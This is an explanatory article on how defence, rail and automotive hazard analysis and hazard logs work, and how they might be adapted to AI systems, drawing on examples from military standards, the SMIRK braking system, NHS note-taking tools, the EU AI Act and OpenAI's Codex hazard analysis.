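# Preliminary hazard analysis and hazard logs for AI development

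## How hazard analysis and hazard logs work in defence and rail

Engineers carry out a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) early in a project, while most of the design is still open, to find out how a system could hurt people and what might prevent it. They record the findings in a hazard log, which lists every hazard the team has found, with its rating, controls and current status. The team keeps the log up to date until the system goes out of service. Both practices belong to system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in weapons, aircraft, railways and similar systems. AI developers have started to borrow them for driving systems and, more recently, for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including some their developers did not plan for.

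Hazard analysis, as borrowed from defence and rail, assumes that a team knows roughly what its system is for and what it can do. That holds for a team analysing a train or a missile, but a team training a large language model is much less sure of either.

### The basic terms: a train door on the wrong side

If a train's doors open on the side away from the platform, the open doorway is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If a passenger then falls onto the track, the fall is an accident, or "mishap" in US military texts. Risk combines the severity of that accident with its probability. A control is a measure that prevents the hazard or limits the harm it does, such as an interlock that keeps the doors closed on any side without a platform. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the interlock in place, for example because the trackside beacon could send the train the wrong platform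 side.

One hazard can lead to several accidents, such as a fall or a collision with a train on the next line, and several hazards can lead to the same accident. A useful log has to show these links in both directions.

### The American tasks: list, analyse, track

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, covers a military system from design to disposal. The edition in force is Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists its main additions, which concern harm to civilians, as well as firmer contract language and minor updates. None of the listed changes affects the tasks and tables described here. A Pentagon working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, raise the possibility of a revision F and then a G. 882E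 remains in force for now, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited it in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026.

Some form of hazard tracking is mandatory whenever a contract invokes the standard, but the contractor has to carry out the detailed tasks only if the contract specifies them.

Task 201 is the preliminary hazard list. Soon after the study of possible solutions begins, the contractor reviews the records of similar and older systems, including accident reports, earlier hazard logs, test documents, safety analyses and disposal plans. The resulting list briefly describes each hazard and its causes. For the train door, the obvious source is the previous fleet's incident file, but a new kind of AI system may have no predecessor with records to review.

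Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis, gives each hazard a first risk rating and a set of possible controls. The contractor works through about twenty sources of hazards, including energy sources, interfaces, bought-in products, human error, maintenance procedures and software. The department names four ways software commands can go wrong, all of which apply to train doors: they can open without a command, fail to open on command, open too early or too late, or respond on the wrong scale, as when every door opens at a platform that is only four carriages long.

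The UK Ministry of Defence's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2007), a procedure the ministry has since replaced, told teams to start early because hazards found late in a project are harder to eliminate. It had them work from what the system should do, before anyone had decided how it would do it.

Severity has four categories in the American standard:

- **Catastrophic (1):** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
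- **Critical (2):** permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal (3):** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible (4):** anything less.

The top category has no ceiling, so one death and ten thousand deaths get the same number.

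The team rates probability from A to F and combines it with severity to get a code such as 1C, which a matrix turns into a risk level. The percentages below come from an example in the standard's appendix and are optional. A team without good data can use the verbal descriptions alone.

| Probability of the accident | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
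| A, Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

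A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium risk, however unlikely the accident, unless the team removes the hazard altogether. Training, warning signs and protective equipment don't count as removal.

These percentages mean little until someone says what they are percentages of. The appendix allows several bases, including the life of one item, flight hours and miles driven. Suppose that passengers fall through wrongly opened doors once in every two million door releases. Per release, that is below one in a million, so the hazard rates 1E, Medium. But a train that makes 200 stops a day for 30 years releases its doors about 2.2 million times. Over its life the expected number of falls is 1.1, the chance of at least one is about two in three, and the same hazard now rates 1A, High. The department obliges each programme to write down its numerical definitions, which at least lets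 a reviewer see which basis the team chose. (Anyone who draws up a hazard table for a language model has to make the same choice, between a rate per answer and a rate over the whole deployment.)

The standard ranks controls by how well they work. The best option is to eliminate the hazard. For example, if every platform on the line is on the left, the train can be built with doors on the left only. The next best is a design change that lowers the risk, such as placing the two release buttons far apart in the cab. Engineered devices such as the interlock rank third, followed by warnings such as a chime, and then signs, procedures and training. The department advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

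Someone must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) specifies who accepts each level of risk. High risks must be accepted by the acquisition executive of the military service or agency concerned, or of the whole department. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the programme executive officer, and the programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks. A representative of the users must formally agree before a High or Serious risk is accepted. If later experience shows that a risk is worse than the team had thought, it must be accepted again.

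All of this goes into the hazard tracking system, which is the American name for the log. Task 106 lists the fields. Here is the train door as a full entry, an illustration with invented details:

| Field | Entry (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Doors release on the side away from the platform |
| System, subsystem | Commuter train, door control |
| Applies to | Door software 2.1 with interlock model B |
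| Requirement | Doors release only beside a platform |
| System mode | Normal service, train standing |
| Causes | Driver presses the wrong button; beacon sends the wrong side; software fault |
| Effect | Open doorway above the track |
| Accident | Passenger falls and dies |
| Initial risk | 1C, High (per train life) |
| Target risk | 1E, Medium |
| Event risk | 1D, Serious, for a four-week trial with staff aboard |
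| Controls | Interlock, present from software 2.1; driver procedure for a failed beacon, draft due in May |
| Verification | Interlock: tests at 40 stations, all passed. Procedure: observation of drivers, due in June |
| Action owners | Manufacturer's door engineer (interlock); operator's head of driver training (procedure) |
| Status | Open |
| Risk acceptance | Trial: programme executive officer, with the operator's agreement, 3 March. Passenger service: pending |
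| Change history | 12 January: new entry from preliminary hazard list. 20 February: interlock tests added. 3 March: trial risk accepted |

The "applies to" field ties the hazard to particular versions of the hardware and software, as Task 106 requires, and the controls are tied to the same versions. When the manufacturer ships software 2.2, the test results in this entry will be for a version the train no longer runs.

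### Software: how much control it has

The matrix needs a probability, and for software the department does not trust one. The likelihood that a single software function will fail is, in its words, "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". So the Department of Defense has engineers rate how much control the software has over hardware that could hurt someone. They combine that rating with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index, and the index fixes how much checking the software needs. For a possible death the scheme looks like this:

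| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls the hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As above |
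| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | As above, without the code analysis |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | None |

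The index measures how much scrutiny the software deserves, and the department warns against reading it as a risk level. However, if a team leaves the tasks for index 1 unfinished, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare the case for accepting a High risk. The table gives no detail on the specific tasks or the evidence they should produce, a gap noted in slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association. The slides also describe a separate guide that the armed services' software safety authorities developed.

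This way of rating is attractive for AI because it doesn't require a failure probability, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a neural network in a new setting. The control category depends instead on what the software is connected to. But a general-purpose model can be connected to many things, so it has no fixed category. The same model might suggest inspection dates to a clerk (category 4), tell an operator to act immediately (category 2), or send commands to machinery with nobody placed to stop it (category 1). The rating therefore applies to the installation, and the company that trained the model may never see most installations.

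The prescribed work is also a poor fit for neural networks. Code analysis makes sense when programmers wrote the behaviour into the code, but a neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply numbers. Its behaviour depends on learned parameters, often billions of them, which no reviewer can read line by line. A team could complete every task for index 1 and still know the model mainly from its tests. The standard also has a gap in coverage, because its categories concern control over hardware and it defines a mishap largely in terms of unintentional harm. For example, a chatbot that helps someone plan a poisoning controls no hardware, and the harm is deliberate.

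The standard's definitions, general requirements and software tables do not mention artificial intelligence, and neither do the 2023 changes that Hales lists. Official work on AI in system safety has begun, however. DeLuca and Vega show the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office as part of the group reviewing the standard. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents an initiative by the US Army's aviation and missile safety office to adapt risk assessment so that AI-enabled systems can go to soldiers.

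Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI differs from traditional software above all in its low-level requirements and their verification, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It cannot yet prescribe a remedy "without architectural mitigation", which in practice means protection from the design of the surrounding system. The door interlock provides this kind of protection, and the American categories reduce the required work for systems with independent safeguards. But where someone could die, categories 1 and 2 carry the same index, so a design has to reach category 3 before the required work shrinks.

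### The British log: SMP11

The American tasks specify what a log contains, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) explains more about how people run one. It uses the definition in the ministry's safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, which describes a hazard log as the "continually updated record of the Hazards, accident sequences and accidents" of a system, together with the risk management for each. An accident sequence is the chain of events from hazard to harm. The log covers conceivable accidents as well as those that have already happened.

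A project opens the log once it has defined the system and its boundary and has begun to look for hazards. From there the steps run as follows:

1. Identify hazards, at first from the preliminary analysis.
2. Develop the accident sequences that could follow from each.
3. Evaluate the risk of each sequence.
4. Record the agreed controls.
5. Give every control an owner.
6. Check for links with hazards and sequences already in the log.
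7. Close the entry, with references to the evidence and a justification that the risk is ALARP.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk meets this British test when the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the safety gained. After closure, the team keeps managing the remaining hazards, adds new ones to the log and issues reports that show the state of the log on a given date.

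In step 5, no one person owns a hazard, apart from whoever holds overall authority for the project, because different people are usually responsible for its controls. The prime contractor might own a design change, the training authority a lesson for maintainers, and the user an operating procedure. In the door entry, the manufacturer can finish its interlock while the operator's procedure is still a draft. Best practice is then to leave the hazard open and treat the ALARP argument as provisional until every control is confirmed complete. The ministry allows an exception in military circumstances, under strict guidelines, for equipment that must enter use before all its controls are complete.

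The ministry also names the events that call for an update:

- someone identifies a new hazard or possible accident, through analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment has changed;
- a relevant incident occurs, perhaps during testing;
- new information comes in about a known hazard, incident or accident;
- the project creates or reissues a safety document.

Regular reviews take place in addition to these. Only a hazard log administrator can add, edit or close entries, and all other users have read-only access.

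The administrator never deletes a hazard from the log, but closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the justification. Suppose a train was bought for a line where every platform is on the left, and the team closed the hazard of doors opening on the wrong side as out of scope because the right-hand doors were permanently locked. Ten years later the operator moves the train to another line and unlocks those doors. Because the old entry is still in the log, an engineer can see the hazard and the reason for closing it, which no longer holds. The defence ministry also has a legal reason to keep closed entries, since a court may ask for the log.

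The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this strictness has a drawback. If the team defines its hazards badly at the start, the audit trail makes it very hard to reorganise them later, so the structure has to be agreed before anyone enters data. That is difficult for a developer who does not yet know what a model can do.

### The rail hazard record and the handover between companies

A railway's hazards are divided among the companies that run the trains, manage the track and platforms, and build or maintain the vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) contains the European rules for assessing risk across these companies, in which the hazard log is called a hazard record. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. A corrected version took effect on 1 January 2021 and, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *European railway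 safety legislation*, still applies in Great Britain. In April 2026, RSSB planned to review its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* towards the end of the year, after the expected release of an updated regulation.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) explains the process that applies in Britain to technical, operational or organisational changes to the mainline railway. The proposer, usually a train operator or an infrastructure manager, first decides whether the change affects safety and then whether it is significant, and must record the reasoning even if the answer is no. For a significant change, the proposer must analyse the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable in at least one of three ways: by following a code of practice, by comparison with a similar system already in use, or by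 estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body then examines how the proposer did this. The first two ways rely on precedent, which a new type of AI system may lack.

In rail, a company that hands over a hazard must do more than notify the company receiving it. The Office of Rail and Road describes two requirements that go beyond ordinary British workplace law: agreements with the other companies that manage the risk or are affected by it, and arrangements for how they will cooperate on the risks they share. The military procedure requires less. When a project finds a hazard that is another project's responsibility, it passes the information to the person with authority there and records this in its own log.

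In the door entry, for example, one of the causes is a beacon that signals the wrong side for the doors. The beacon is on the infrastructure manager's track, so the train's manufacturer can neither inspect it nor correct it when a platform moves. A note in the manufacturer's log would prove that the manufacturer sent a warning. An agreement would also specify who checks the beacon after building work and who tells the train operator if it is wrong.

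## Deciding which uses the analysis must cover

A British defence project opens its hazard log once the team has defined the system and its boundary. Most of a train's boundary is physical, but a team analysing a machine-learning model has to decide which uses the analysis covers, under what conditions, and how far to follow the output after it leaves the model. The developer of a pedestrian detector can decide this fairly precisely, while the developer of a general-purpose model can do so only for uses that someone has already chosen.

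### A pedestrian detector on an empty road

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system, so that they could publish a complete safety case for a machine-learning component (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image, and if it recognises a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power.

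The team deliberately kept SMIRK's operating domain (the stated conditions and uses for the system) very small. It covers driving on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h. It includes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in one direction at a constant speed. Even so, the safety case needed 34 separate pieces of evidence and argument.

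At a workshop with all the partner organisations, the team identified two kinds of hazard: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when it shouldn't ("ghost braking"). The team judged that ghost braking could also kill, and that the driver would have no chance to counteract it, whereas the driver can still brake when SMIRK misses a pedestrian.

To turn these hazards into something engineers can test a neural network against, the team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, illustrate it with a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing:

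1. The hazard analysis of the whole car shows how a wrong output from the detector could contribute to an accident.
2. Engineers give the detector a safety requirement that makes no mention of machine learning. At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.
3. They translate this into terms that fit the model. The box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
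4. They add requirements for performance, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting people, and for robustness, such as detecting people in any pose and across a defined range of lighting.

Borg and colleagues reused the 0.93 for SMIRK after checking that it was feasible. They also let the network miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and required that in 99% of five-image sequences it miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The sequence rule is harder to meet. If every image carried an independent 7% chance of a miss, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, four times the 1% allowed. Real misses probably also come in runs, since a pedestrian who is hard to detect because of an unusual coat will still be wearing it in the next image, a tenth of a second later.

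These numbers hold only inside the operating domain. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so a detector with a range of 80 metres provides just enough distance for the full four seconds. At 110 km/h the same detector would first detect a stationary pedestrian with 2.6 seconds left. Using SMIRK on a faster road therefore requires revisiting the requirements.

AMLAS starts from hazards that someone else has found. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume in the argument that the requirements passed down to the component are correct, and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle. But they tell engineers to analyse the model's outputs for new ways to fail and to report these back to the system-level analysis. Without this feedback, a team that had never thought of ghost braking could meet its limit on missed pedestrians with a model that brakes for every traffic cone.

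### Harm without a fault

The SMIRK team took its system-level process from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the car industry standard known as SOTIF. It deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, while the older ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken sensor. Suppose a man carries a mattress across the road and the network fails to detect him because its training data included nobody of that shape. The camera worked and the code ran as written, but the detector wasn't good enough for the scene. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself. It leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of a feature.

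ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them, and aims to shrink the two hazardous areas. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, engineers test the known hazardous scenarios first and change the design if the results are poor. Then they look for unknown ones. If a test reveals a new hazardous scenario, such as the man with the mattress, the team has to deal with it like the known ones. Finally, the team estimates how likely a car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found, and either accepts that residual risk or changes the design again.

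The team can make this estimate because the operating domain defines which driving conditions to test. If 30,000 km of test driving reveal no new hazardous scenario, a standard statistical bound puts the rate of new scenarios below one per 10,000 km, with 95% confidence. But the bound is valid only if the test driving resembles the driving customers will do, and a general-purpose model has no settled equivalent of customer driving to test against.

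Even for vehicles, a description of the operating domain is limited by human understanding of what varies (Ryan and McDermid, 2024, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*). A neural network may react to differences that no engineer thought to list.

A second edition of the SOTIF standard is some way off, since ISO had it only at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Hazards outside the domain, and hazards found on the road

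SMIRK assists a driver, whereas UL 4600, published by the US safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a hazard log, but any reasonable way of listing hazards could be acceptable. UL provides long lists of prompts. In the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it treats these lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add their own items.

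A team can exclude a difficult condition from the operating domain, but UL requires it to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. If a team excludes snow, for instance, its safety case still has to cover snow that nobody forecast. The team might argue that the car can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is rare enough locally for the occasional stop to be acceptable. SMIRK's domain shows why this rule is useful. It excludes other traffic, including the driver behind, who is obviously at risk when a car brakes for something that isn't there. On a real road, the team would need to argue that the risk to that driver is acceptable.

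UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to catch what the analysis missed. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. For a driverless car, the claim might be that the camera network recognises pedestrians in time to stop. An indicator could measure how often the laser scanner picks up a person a full second before the network does. If the figure crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the team has to find the cause. It may need to add a newly found hazard to its indicators, revise the safety case or retrain the network. Meanwhile, it can slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the fleet off the road. A team cannot rely only on indicators that count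 past accidents, because UL 4600 also requires some that give warning beforehand.

Ratiu and colleagues also note that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a safety case contains too many claims for each to have an indicator. They suggest monitoring for accidents that happen without warning from any lower-level indicator. Such an accident would be good evidence that the team's understanding of the hazards is incomplete, but someone may have to be hurt before the monitor detects anything.

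### A general-purpose model with one stated use

An AI note-taking tool sold to hospitals has one purpose, but it may well contain a general-purpose language model. The tool drafts a note from what is said in a consultation, and the clinician checks it. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on these tools called for compliance with two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both standards require a hazard log.

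Both logs are necessary because neither party can see the whole accident sequence. Suppose the tool drops "no" from "no penicillin allergy", or leaves out a real allergy. The supplier can measure how often this happens with different accents and microphones, but only the hospital can find out whether tired clinicians read the draft before signing it and whether the note then goes straight to the pharmacy.

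The NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which isn't specific to AI, divides the work in a similar way. Its hazard log lists hazards, mitigations and a residual risk score for the standard itself. According to the accompanying safety report, on a page last updated in July 2026, further mitigations are expected as vendors and sites carry out their own clinical risk assessments.

With one stated use, the analysts regain much of the information the SMIRK team had, including who uses the output, where it goes and who is supposed to catch an error. However, the underlying model can still do everything it could before. If the product has a text box, some doctors will ask it for a diagnosis, and the analysts should log that use as foreseeable even if the instructions forbid it. The supplier may also depend on another company's model, and an update to that model can change the error rate even if the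 rest of the product stays the same.

### Systems and models in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets one boundary for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. The provider must consider the system's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and data gathered after the system goes on the market. A company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The Act's approach to high-risk systems is close to how safety engineers work, and *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* proposes using the operating domain to help meet the Act's requirements for them.

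A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to start such an analysis from. The Act therefore gives providers of the most capable models a separate duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply. Signatories must look for systemic risks in general and always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

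The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems would apply from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the first date to December 2027 at the latest, and the second to August 2028 at the latest. Dates copied from the 2024 text may therefore be wrong.

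The international standards are of limited help with general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, finds that ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, mainly address narrow AI. ISO/IEC 23894 also builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. Article 9 of the EU AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company can cause while meeting its own objectives. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate risk-management standard, prEN 18228, to support the Act.

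### Why the list cannot be shown to be complete

The main objection to hazard analysis for general-purpose models is that nobody can show that the list of hazards is complete. Whether something is a hazard depends on the setting. For example, a wrong dose is dangerous in a draft hospital note but harmless in a novel. People can put a general-purpose model to almost any use, so there is no limit to the settings, and users keep discovering abilities that the developer didn't know about. SMIRK's team couldn't prove that its list was complete either, but it could test a representative sample of conditions within SMIRK's domain and estimate how much it had missed.

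Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, made an early version of this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She observes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without asking where it will operate. She argues that without an operating domain, evaluating the risk of general models has become "intractable" because they have so many applications. Aviation regulators don't face this problem because they certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposes defining an operating domain for each intended use and assessing the risks of each use separately.

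Khlaaf proposes describing such a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. She based this partly on an earlier hazard analysis for OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, though she considers the sources of hazard it lists too general to work from. Her lists are only a baseline, but they include 17 areas of application and eight kinds of people. These two headings alone give 136 combinations. The developer of the underlying model would in principle need to cover them all, while the developer of the note-taking tool needs only a few.

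Collman, Rogero and Brewer take the objection further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They reviewed the safety frameworks that five AI companies had in early 2025 and found that these concentrated on dangers the companies could already describe. The petroleum industry, by contrast, investigates incidents and near misses partly to turn "unknown" risks into documented ones, much as SOTIF does with scenarios. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has thought of, even if the estimate is a guess. It would at least expose a developer's assumptions to criticism. But it would not tell an engineer which control to build, and without a defined domain there is little to check it against.

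Ziosi and colleagues break the problem into more specific gaps:

- **Misuse:** most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.
- **Boundaries between companies:** a customer who fine-tunes a model is both a user and a producer, and there is no standard way to record which company is responsible for what at the points where their products meet.
- **Deployment context:** many developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and give less attention to the tools, access and settings that determine its effects.
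- **Past incidents:** AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted publicity, and they contain nothing about events that have yet to happen.

The reviewers class the first and third problems as failures to apply broadly accepted methods, and the boundary and incident problems as challenges to traditional risk management itself. This seems right, because a company could start listing misuses immediately, but the railway practice of agreeing who manages a shared hazard works only if the companies know of each other.

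### Analysing each deployment, or working back from disasters

Khlaaf's approach of analysing each deployment fits existing safety practice best, and the NHS arrangement shows that it is workable. But it misses undeclared uses. A person who asks a general chatbot to help plan a cyberattack has no hazard log, and neither does a small firm that connects the chatbot to its payroll without telling anyone. The approach handles shared causes badly. If a thousand hospitals use tools built on one model, an update could introduce the same error in all of them on the same day, while each hospital's log shows only a local hazard of moderate severity. It also doesn't cover accidents before deployment, while the developer is training or testing the model.

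Alternatively, the analysis can start from a few severe outcomes and work back. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, looked for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and then for the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Developers can test for those abilities without knowing every use. Ziosi and colleagues report some support for this approach from Koessler and Schuett, who recommended "fishbone" diagrams for cases of high uncertainty. These diagrams trace an outcome back to its possible causes. Koessler and Schuett also warned that they are poorly suited to causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between developers.

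An analysis that works back from outcomes can only start from those someone has listed. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues commend the company for admitting the gap but object that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. They also point out that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later get more out of it with better tools or further training.

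Both methods miss some harms. Suppose a general chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about medicine doses to many people at home. No hospital has deployed the chatbot for that purpose, so the harm isn't in any hospital's hazard log, and no single case is severe enough to appear on a list of catastrophes.

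## Drawing up and ranking the first hazard list

Once a developer has decided which uses to cover, the next step is to find and rank the hazards. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex, a GPT model it had further trained on public code from GitHub (not the later coding agent of the same name). The model is now obsolete, but the published tables still show how hazards were first rated, what controls were applied, and how the hazards were then rated again.

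### Codex: tests first, hazards second

The American military standard has teams list hazards long before they have a system to test. Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex before listing its hazards. They admit that this may seem counter-intuitive, but point out that a conventional analysis relies on knowing roughly what the system can do and how it fails. An engineer who lists the hazards of a train door already knows that doors open, close and jam, but nobody had that kind of knowledge about a large language model.

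The team graded Codex by the difficulty of the request rather than the complexity of the code it produced. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could add a simple safeguard, such as a check against division by zero, but it failed whenever a task required several processes to run at once without interfering with each other. It did best on problems that fit into a single function or module and was far from able to handle the requirements for a whole aircraft. These findings were uncertain because a single word in the prompt could determine whether the answer was right, and an expert had to interpret the outputs by hand.

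With these results as a baseline, the team looked for hazards in six groups of sources:

- applications, such as code that treats some groups of people worse than others;
- alignment, meaning how far the model does what the user intended;
- system design and implementation, such as an interface that makes users overconfident;
- regulatory and legal oversight, such as unclear liability when someone unknowingly uses licensed code;
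- defence and security;
- economic and environmental impacts, such as the loss of programming jobs.

The groups overlap. Insecure code, for instance, appears under applications in the published summary, although security has a group of its own.

### Severity, probability and the decisions they trigger

The military severity categories cover injury, environmental damage and financial loss, but omit much of the harm a language model can cause. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore defined four kinds of loss. The first, direct harm, includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property and infringement of human rights. The second is incitement, manipulation or radicalisation, and the third is discriminatory harm, such as hidden bias in screening loan applicants. The fourth, "consequential error", is a false belief or bad judgement that makes someone's life worse, which excludes trivial errors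 such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

The team added these losses to four severity categories that otherwise resemble the military ones but omit the sums of money. Catastrophic (1) also covers direct harm and loss of the system. Critical (2) also covers manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital, and consequential errors that affect many people. Major (3) covers injuries or consequential errors that affect a few people, and Minor (4) covers injuries or errors with no lasting effect.

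The wording is ambiguous. One example of direct harm is abusive text that makes someone suffer, so a literal reader would put an upsetting message in the same category as a death. Discrimination seems to count as Critical only if people may end up in hospital, yet the team rated biased code as Critical when its listed effects are misgendering and harmful stereotypes. Perhaps the team was thinking of errors that affect many people.

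For probability, the team used five levels with the same names as the military ones, from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E). It often had no data from which to calculate a figure, so it used the test results to inform its estimates. The tables don't state whether a probability applies to one completion, one user or the whole service. Together, severity and probability give a risk index, which determines what management must do:

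| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Stop | Stop | Stop | Management review |
| B, Probable | Stop | Stop | Upper management decides | Management review |
| C, Occasional | Stop | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | No review |
| D, Remote | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Management review | No review |
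| E, Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | No review |

"Stop" means the risk is unacceptable and the company must halt operations and fix the problem immediately. Risks that go to upper management for a decision are undesirable, but executives may accept them. The remaining risks are acceptable, some with a review and some without.

Khlaaf and colleagues published three simplified rows as an illustration:

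| Hazard | Before controls | Controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex writes biased code, for example code that assumes there are only two genders | 2B: stop | Usage policies, blocked completions, documentation, more careful choice of training data | 2C: upper management decides |
| Codex continues a programmer's buggy code with more bugs | 2B: stop | Code-checking and security tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C: upper management decides |
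| Codex helps malicious groups build safety-critical systems, such as weapons | 1E: management review | Rate limits, limits on generating nested and helper functions | 3E: management review |

In the first two rows, lowering the probability by one level changes the risk from one that requires stopping to one that executives may accept. One level is a tenfold drop on the military standard's optional scale. The table lists ways to verify the controls, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output, but it gives no results. Red teamers can show that Codex still writes biased code, but they would find it much harder to show how often it does so in ordinary use. The decision to continue therefore depends on a judgement that the probability falls from B to C. The team also noted that it matters who bears the harm from biased code, which the index cannot represent.

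The third row is odd in a different way. The rating falls by two severity categories, but the decision stays the same, since 1E and 3E both require only a management review. It is also unclear how the controls could make the harm less severe. Rate limits might slow a malicious group or make it give up, but if the group builds a working weapon anyway, the weapon is just as deadly. Controls like these would normally lower the probability, as the interlock does for the train door, but the hazard was already at E, the lowest level on the scale. The team may have lowered the severity because it had no other way to record an improvement.

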